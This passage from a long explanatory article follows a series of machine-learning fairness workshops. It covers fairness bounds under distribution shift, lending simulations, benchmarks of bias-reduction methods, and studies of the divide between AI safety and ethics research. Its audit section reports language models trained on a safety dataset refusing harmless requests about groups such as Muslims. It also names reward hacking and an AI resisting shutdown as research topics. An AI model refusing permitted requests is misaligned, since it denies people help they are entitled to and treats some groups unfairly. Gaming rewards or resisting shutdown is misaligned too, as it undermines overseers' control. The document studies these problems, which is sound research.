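They tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Hypothetical classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They moved some classifiers from one state to another, where the shift was closer to covariate shift, and others from 2014 to 2018 within a state, where it was closer to label shift. For the shifts from 2014 to 2018, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in the gap, as a bound should, but was of the right order of magnitude. For the shifts between states, the demographic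 parity bound was useful only for some approval thresholds. Real shifts often combine both kinds, and adding the two bounds doesn't cover that case without further information.

### Lending that changes the borrowers

Sometimes decisions change the population they apply to. Miriam Rateike, Isabel Valera and Patrick Forré's *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) proposed a way to choose a lending policy for its eventual effect. The three had a talk in the 2023 workshop, which Dieng and colleagues list without a title, but the paper carries the workshop's name. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for its 2024 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency has the same title and authors, so the talk and the conference paper match.

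The model works as follows:

1. Each person has a sensitive attribute *s* and a credit score *x*. The chance of repaying depends on both.
2. The policy gives the chance *π* that a person with that score and attribute gets a loan.
3. The score then moves to a new value *k*, with a probability that depends on the old score, the decision, whether the person could repay and possibly the sensitive attribute. Adding up over the possible decisions and outcomes gives the chance of moving from *x* to *k*.
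4. These chances form a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If every score is reachable from every other and the scores don't move in a fixed cycle, each group settles into a single distribution of scores, wherever it started.
5. A computer searches for a policy whose settled distribution meets a chosen target, such as the highest profit subject to equal opportunity.

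A hypothetical lender uses only two scores, low and high. Each year, 10% of high scorers drop to low, and a low scorer moves up only by getting a loan and repaying it. The lender approves half of the low scorers of each sex. Among those approved, 60% of men and 40% of women repay, so 30% of low-scoring men and 20% of low-scoring women move up each year. Eventually 75% of men but only 67% of women have high scores. If the lender instead approves 75% of low-scoring women, 30% of them move up each year, and the share of women with high scores also settles at 75%. If only 20% of women start with high scores, that share reaches 42% after one year and 55% after two at the higher approval rate.

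The model allows a policy to treat men and women with the same score differently, and this one does. That could be illegal in many countries, and a rule that ignored sex might not be able to reach the same target. Rateike and colleagues also point out that equal scores don't guarantee equal access to loans. In some cases no policy meets the target, which they consider useful to know because no sequence of policies could then converge to it.

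The simulations used a real dataset of FICO credit scores, sorted into four bands, with race as the sensitive attribute. The data are a snapshot, so Rateike and colleagues had to assume how scores change over time. In their main scenario, borrowers' scores were likely to rise if they repaid and stayed the same if they defaulted. The assumption about defaulting is generous, because a default normally damages a credit record.

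The profit-seeking long-term policy with an equal opportunity constraint settled to the same distribution from each of ten random starting populations. Rateike and colleagues also compared it with models retrained at every step. The retrained fair model achieved fairness by lending to everyone. The long-term policy settled at about the same level of fairness and made only slightly less profit than a retrained model that ignored fairness.

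The wait could be a problem, though. In a second comparison, a policy designed to raise people's ability to repay was less unfair than the equal opportunity policy for about 40 steps, but highly unfair after that. If a step is a year, 40 steps is most of a working life. The rules for how scores change would have to stay the same throughout, and few datasets follow people long enough to estimate those rules.

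### Which bias-reduction method is best?

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, a paper Farnadi co-wrote for the 2024 workshop, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argued that the best-performing method in a fairness benchmark depends heavily on how the benchmark's creators trained the models. This matters to anyone who uses benchmarks to choose among the many published methods for making models fairer.

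They started from the code of an existing benchmark, whose creators had trained every method with one standard setting and rated a method called HSIC the best overall. They used seven prediction tasks on tables of personal data, drawn from the Adult, COMPAS, German credit, Bank Marketing and KDD Census datasets, and from US census data on income and employment. The sensitive attribute was race in five tasks and age in the other two.

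All seven methods act during training. DiffDP, DiffEOdd and DiffEOpp penalize gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, respectively. HSIC and PRemover penalize statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute and what the model computes. AdvDebias and LAFTR train the model against a second network that learns to predict the sensitive attribute. For each dataset, Ganesh and colleagues tried seven combinations of batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update), learning rate (how large each update is) and network shape. They also varied the strength of each method and the random seed.

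On the Adult data, HSIC did best under the benchmark's setting, but PRemover and DiffDP equalled or beat it under other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had been unremarkable, gave good fairness scores. HSIC was also not the clear winner on COMPAS or German credit. HSIC compares examples within a batch, and the models trained in small batches on these two small datasets. The benchmark's averages hid this result because most of its datasets were large.

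Ganesh and colleagues then kept only each method's best trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. They show this in scatter plots and don't count how often ranks changed, so "competitive" is partly a judgement by eye. Keeping the best of many runs also makes every method look better than it is, since some runs do well by luck, and probably makes the methods look more alike than they are. Still, the results are good evidence against trusting a ranking from a single setting.

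If many methods are about equally fair and accurate, other differences start to matter, such as training time. On KDD Census, DiffDP took 6 minutes 50 seconds to train, almost the same as a model with no fairness method, and HSIC took just over 10 minutes. The methods also differ in how arbitrary their predictions are. Ganesh and colleagues measured *ambiguity*, the share of people whose prediction changes depending on which of several similarly good models is used. On Adult it was 17% for ordinary training, 28% for HSIC and 47% for AdvDebias. On COMPAS it was 93% even for ordinary training. A person could reasonably object to a decision that a different random seed would have reversed, even if the gap between groups is small.

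### One distance for fairness and robustness

The 2021 call linked individual fairness to local robustness, a link that depends on a shared measure of distance between people. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) tried to supply that measure in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*. The paper pursues the workshop's theme, but there is no evidence that the workshop prompted it, and the February 2024 preprint cites none of the papers in the 2021 proceedings.

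Their distance is zero between a person and their counterfactual twin, meaning the same person with a different sensitive attribute, and it changes smoothly as the person's other background facts change. To compute it, an analyst works out those background facts for two people, as in the test for counterfactual fairness, and measures how far apart the two sets of facts are.

In the lender's causal model, discrimination lowers a woman's pay by $8,000 a year, so a woman who earns $45,000 is at distance zero from a man who earns $53,000. The people within $2,000 of her are women earning $43,000 to $47,000 and men earning $51,000 to $55,000. A rule that gives all of them the same decision is counterfactually fair to her and robust to small errors in her income. The lender's $50,000 threshold fails because it refuses all the women in this group and approves all the men.

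The distance depends on the causal model. Ehyaei and colleagues proved that, in general, no amount of data can determine the distance unless the analyst knows the model's equations. They give an example of two models that predict the same observations and the same results for every possible experiment, but different twins for one person. The result supports doubts that participants raised at the 2022 workshop about whether data can settle counterfactual questions.

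They avoid this by learning the distance from examples. A neural network trains on pairs of people with a known distance, pairs marked as close or not close, or sets of three people marked to show which of the other two is closer to the first. A second procedure, ECAPIFY, then trains the classifier. It penalizes the classifier for errors on a person's twins and for errors that change quickly with small changes around those twins. ECAPIFY adapts a method that needed the full causal model, from *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, a 2024 paper by Ehyaei, Farnadi and others.

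The preprint's experiments used Adult, COMPAS and two synthetic datasets. On Adult, with the smaller of two radii, the network correctly predicted whether two people were close 95% of the time after training on exact distances. It was correct 82% of the time after training on close-or-not labels and 62% after training on sets of three. ECAPIFY reduced unfair and fragile decisions about as well as the method that is given the causal model. It did better than ordinary training and standard adversarial training, and kept high accuracy.

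These results are encouraging but limited. The real datasets had only three features each (sex, age and education for Adult), and the labels came from a causal model the researchers had assumed. A lender without such a model would need another source of labels, probably people's judgements about who is similar. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that suitable real data is lacking and that ECAPIFY is not guaranteed to find the right distance. The same three researchers obtained error bounds for a related approach without a known causal model in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, a 2024 paper on training for the worst case among populations similar to the training data.

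### Deployed systems and language models

None of the five projects included a test on a deployed system or a large language model. The two sets of bounds are proven mathematically, but a field trial could show whether their assumptions are realistic, for example about how much of a lender's data is corrupt or how far its applicants change in a year. The lending simulations are weaker evidence because their results could change if borrowers' scores responded differently than assumed. A lender with several years of records could fairly easily check how scores respond.

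Some of this work would apply to language models more easily than the rest. The label-shift bound applies to any fixed rule that gives a yes-or-no answer, so a bank that screens loan applications with a language model could use it without examining the model's internals. The bank would need only the model's approval rates among people who would repay and among those who would not, and a limit on how much repayment rates might change. The bound has no obvious meaning for a model that writes free text. The comparison of bias-reduction methods relied on training small networks many times, which is impractical for a large language model. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that when retraining is too expensive, developers should prefer methods with stable results, even if another method's best run is better.

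Farnadi has worked on language models separately. ML Anthology's *Farnadi, Golnoosh* lists 2025 papers on false statements by language models, cultural stereotypes in multilingual models, and whether language models can reliably judge other models' output. Judging by their titles, these papers address different questions and do not test the earlier results.

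## How far the workshops connected fairness with safety research

The workshops took up two topics that fairness shares with AI safety research. In 2021 they covered robustness, a subject both fields study, and in 2026 they covered alignment, which often means training a model on people's preferences and offers methods both fields can use. There is much less evidence that the workshops built ties with the AI safety community, the researchers who try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue unintended goals.

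*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, lists robustness to distribution shift as one of its five problems. A paper on whether a lender's rule stays fair when the pool of applicants changes therefore addresses a recognized safety problem, even if the people who wrote it have had no contact with safety researchers.

### What the organizers called their subject

From 2020 to 2024, the organizers seem to have used the word "safety" only once in their public abstracts and emailed calls, in Dieng's 2024 call. The 2023 abstract is blank. Their usual term was *trustworthy machine learning*. In 2021 Schrouff and colleagues used it for robustness, fairness, interpretability and privacy, and the 2022 abstract published by NeurIPS also listed accountability and security. In 2020 Dieng and colleagues hoped that interpretability would help algorithms "align with our societal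 values on fairness", using "align" in its everyday sense.

Trustworthy machine learning covers properties that a user might want from a model, and a concern such as an AI system resisting being switched off doesn't obviously fit under it. Before 2024, a safety researcher looking through calls for workshops would probably have skipped this one.

A few safety researchers did contribute to the workshops. The 2023 programme that Dieng and colleagues organized includes papers co-written by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, known for work on how AI systems can learn what people want, and Javier Rando, who studies attacks on the safeguards of language models. The workshops therefore had somewhat more contact with safety research than the organizers' vocabulary suggests.

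### The 2026 workshop

The sixth workshop took place on 26 April 2026. In the abstract that ICLR published, the organizers argued that AI had moved from models that predict to agents that plan and carry out complex goals, and that fairness frameworks designed for prediction "no longer suffice".

The lender example shows what the organizers may have had in mind. Suppose an AI agent now handles the applications and approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The demographic parity gap in approvals is zero. But the agent asked 40 of the women and 15 of the men for extra documents, which delayed each of those loans by three weeks. The old measure still works if someone applies it to the requests, where the gap is 0.25. But an agent takes many such steps, and nobody has listed in advance which of them matter. The organizers' claim is fair if it means that the old tools are incomplete rather than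 obsolete.

The nine topics in Dieng's call include fairness in learning people's values and preferences, oversight of agents, ways to measure the fairness of agents, cultural differences in alignment, and trade-offs between fairness, alignment and performance. The organizers still welcomed general work on fairness, including its links with robustness and interpretability.

Preference modelling is the topic with the clearest fairness problem. Developers show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the kind of reply that people choose. A common version assumes that

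P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a short answer about a loan, and the other 30, mostly recent immigrants, prefer one that explains the terms. The difference in scores is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the short answer. A system trained only to earn high scores will give everyone the short answer. The reward model has predicted the group's choices correctly, and nearly a third of the people have lost out.

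The organizers had adopted alignment as a subject, but neither the 2026 abstract nor Dieng's call mentions the broader subject of safety. ICLR ran a separate workshop, *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*, at the same hours, so anyone interested in both the fairness and the safety of agents had to choose one or move between rooms. The two workshops had no organizers in common.

The programme from Tang and colleagues lists 138 people in 27 groups of authors. At least two groups include people known for safety research. One consists of Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy. Conmy works on interpretability, and he and Arcuschin have studied whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Another includes Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who co-wrote a formal definition of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what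 its designers wanted.

Apart from Farnadi, only three of the 138 authors were also on the 2021 or 2023 programme: Isabel Valera, Marcos Raimundo and Rizal Fathony. The small overlap may be due to the new theme or to the move from NeurIPS to ICLR.

Fathony is an example of a link through methods. In 2021 he was an author of a poster on fair and robust ranking, and his 2026 co-authors include Souradip Chakraborty and Furong Huang, who work on aligning models with human preferences. The safety researchers in the other two groups don't seem to have written their papers with anyone from the earlier fairness programmes. Farnadi's paper, written with Edie Pearman, Mina Arzaghi, Florian Carichon and two others, has no obvious co-author from the safety community.

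### An audit of safety training data

Farnadi's group has examined alignment methods more directly outside the workshops. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), she, her student Khaoula Chehbouni and three colleagues at McGill and Mila audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers use to make language models safer. The AI company Anthropic released the dataset in 2022, and by the time of the audit, researchers had cited it more than 1,000 times and used it to train over 200 models.

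Anthropic built the dataset from conversations between paid workers and a language model. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply, and the other was recorded as preferred. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get varied conversations, which included questions about violent crimes and about alphabet soup.

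Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 harmless conversations to develop categories. They then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred replies themselves:

| Category | What the preferred reply does | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | Refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
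| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or insults a minority group | 43.7% |

So in over two fifths of the sample the workers had been choosing between a bad reply and a worse one. This matters because of how training uses the choices. Chehbouni and colleagues used *direct preference optimization*, which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, it minimizes

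−log *σ*( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] ).

Here *π* is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, *π*₀ is its probability under a fixed copy from before this stage, *σ*(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and *β* was 0.1. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is initially zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

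Suppose that in one pair a refusal was preferred to a plan for a burglary, and in another a vague plan was preferred to a detailed one. The formula treats the two pairs alike and doesn't mark the vague plan as a bad answer. Before this stage, the researchers had also trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, which would have included vague plans.

Few of the preferred replies in the dataset are acceptable, so a model trained on it gets few chances to learn that refusals are best. It could in principle still learn this if refusals beat vague plans in other pairs, since the comparisons are only meant to teach a ranking. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that models will instead learn to fail, because a nonsensical reply was often preferred.

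The dataset also has a fairness problem. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in prompts from the harmless part, while "American", "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part. A model might therefore learn to treat "Muslim" and "Jewish" as warning signs. To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. They chose these older models because they had not been through extensive safety training.

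They found that training on the dataset can cause *exaggerated safety*, in which a model refuses harmless requests because of a word or topic, and that the effect differs between demographic groups. The demographic parity gap can also measure this difference. If a model refuses 30 of 100 harmless questions about Muslims and 10 of 100 about young people, the gap is 0.20, the same as the lender's original gap between men and women.

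The counts are strong evidence of what the dataset contains, although the people who made the argument also did the labelling. The training results are harder to extend to the systems of 2026, which are far larger and trained on other data as well. Using small, old models made it easier to identify the cause of the refusals, but it also made the experiments less realistic.

In the audit, Chehbouni, Farnadi and their colleagues also object to a "safety bundle", meaning the treatment of privacy leaks, social bias, crime and offensive language as one problem called harm. They argue that reducing leaks may need different expertise from reducing bias, and that safety training can itself create unfairness. This theme seems less common in Farnadi's interviews. Judging by their titles, those she lists up to 2023 are about bias, fairness and discrimination.

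### Two attempts to measure the divide

Whether the workshops could have brought the communities together depends partly on how far apart they were. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this from who writes papers with whom. They treat fairness as part of AI ethics. Starting from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. That left 6,442, and each received a score:

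score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched.

Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors in a similar way and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind.

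This is good evidence of separation, but the two camps are less distinct than the figure suggests, since the same scoring classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, which is normal in science. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

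Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by where they came from. Their 1,775 ethics papers are from two conferences, FAccT and AIES (the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints. A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and from 1 to 4 on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high:

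| Engagement | Combination | Name | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Low | High | Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |

The scores are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and it improved after they read the model's reasons. "Disengagement" is also a harsh word for a paper that had no need to discuss the other field.

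The two methods can classify the same kind of paper in opposite ways. Roytburg and Miller would probably count a proof about fairness under distribution shift as mixed, since it would match keywords of both kinds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count it as disengaged if it never discussed safety research as a field. Much of the work from the 2021 workshop is of this sort, so it connected the two fields only if working on a shared problem counts as a connection.

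Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and distribution shift. They also found that the fields connect most directly on questions of values. Of the 59 critical bridging papers, about 31% were on moral reasoning and 25% on reward models, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. None were on robustness to attacks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. On this evidence, the organizers' move from robustness to alignment brought them to the area where contact between the fields is most common.

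Neither study can show whether the workshops had any effect. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers only if they appeared in a conference's proceedings, and this series published its papers in separate volumes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from the two conferences. Either study could include a workshop paper if a conference later published it, as FAccT did with the lending paper by Rateike, Valera and Forré. Both teams also finished collecting papers before the 2026 workshop.

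### Do shared programmes build links?

Roytburg and Miller think fairness and safety research can be brought together. They recommend joint workshops and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. The fairness workshops did not go that far, but in 2026 they offered a subject common to both fields, and safety researchers submitted papers. Researchers who had never seen their work as fairness research may have found that reward models raise the same questions as loan decisions.

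Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a less hopeful possibility, compartmentalized coexistence, in which groups present their own work at the same venue without engaging with each other or discussing their hard disagreements. The 2026 programme looks closer to this so far, since the authors known for safety research seem to have come with their usual collaborators. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not assume that the communities should merge. Separate groups may explore more ideas, and a workshop could be useful simply by letting each learn what the other knows.

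Differences in method may separate fairness and safety research as much as differences in subject. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so their respondents were probably more open to collaboration than most researchers. The fairness workshops attracted mostly technical papers, whose authors may have more in common with technical safety researchers than with social scientists who study discrimination.

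Records of co-authorship before and after each workshop would be better evidence than programmes. Valera and Raimundo were on different papers in 2023 and shared one in 2026, but both already worked on fairness, so this is a link within that field. Of the eleven other people who have organized the workshops, only Prakhar Ganesh appears among Farnadi's co-authors on the 28 papers listed by ML Anthology, and the two were writing together before he became an organizer. The list is incomplete (it omits the audit), but it suggests that running a workshop together does not usually lead to joint research.

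Testing whether a workshop led to new collaborations would require a comparison group. Suppose 100 pairs, each made up of a fairness researcher and a safety researcher, attended a workshop. Two pairs had written together in the three years before it, and six did in the three years after. If the number rose from two to five among 100 similar pairs at other workshops, the workshop could account for at most one of the four extra collaborations. The rest would reflect wider growth in interest in the subject.

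Simon Lacoste-Julien, who works at Mila, as Farnadi does, had a paper in the December 2023 workshop and one with Farnadi at ICLR in 2024. The ICLR paper did not result from the workshop, because submissions were due in September 2023. It is too early to tell whether the April 2026 workshop led to collaborations, because any that began there would only now be producing their first papers.
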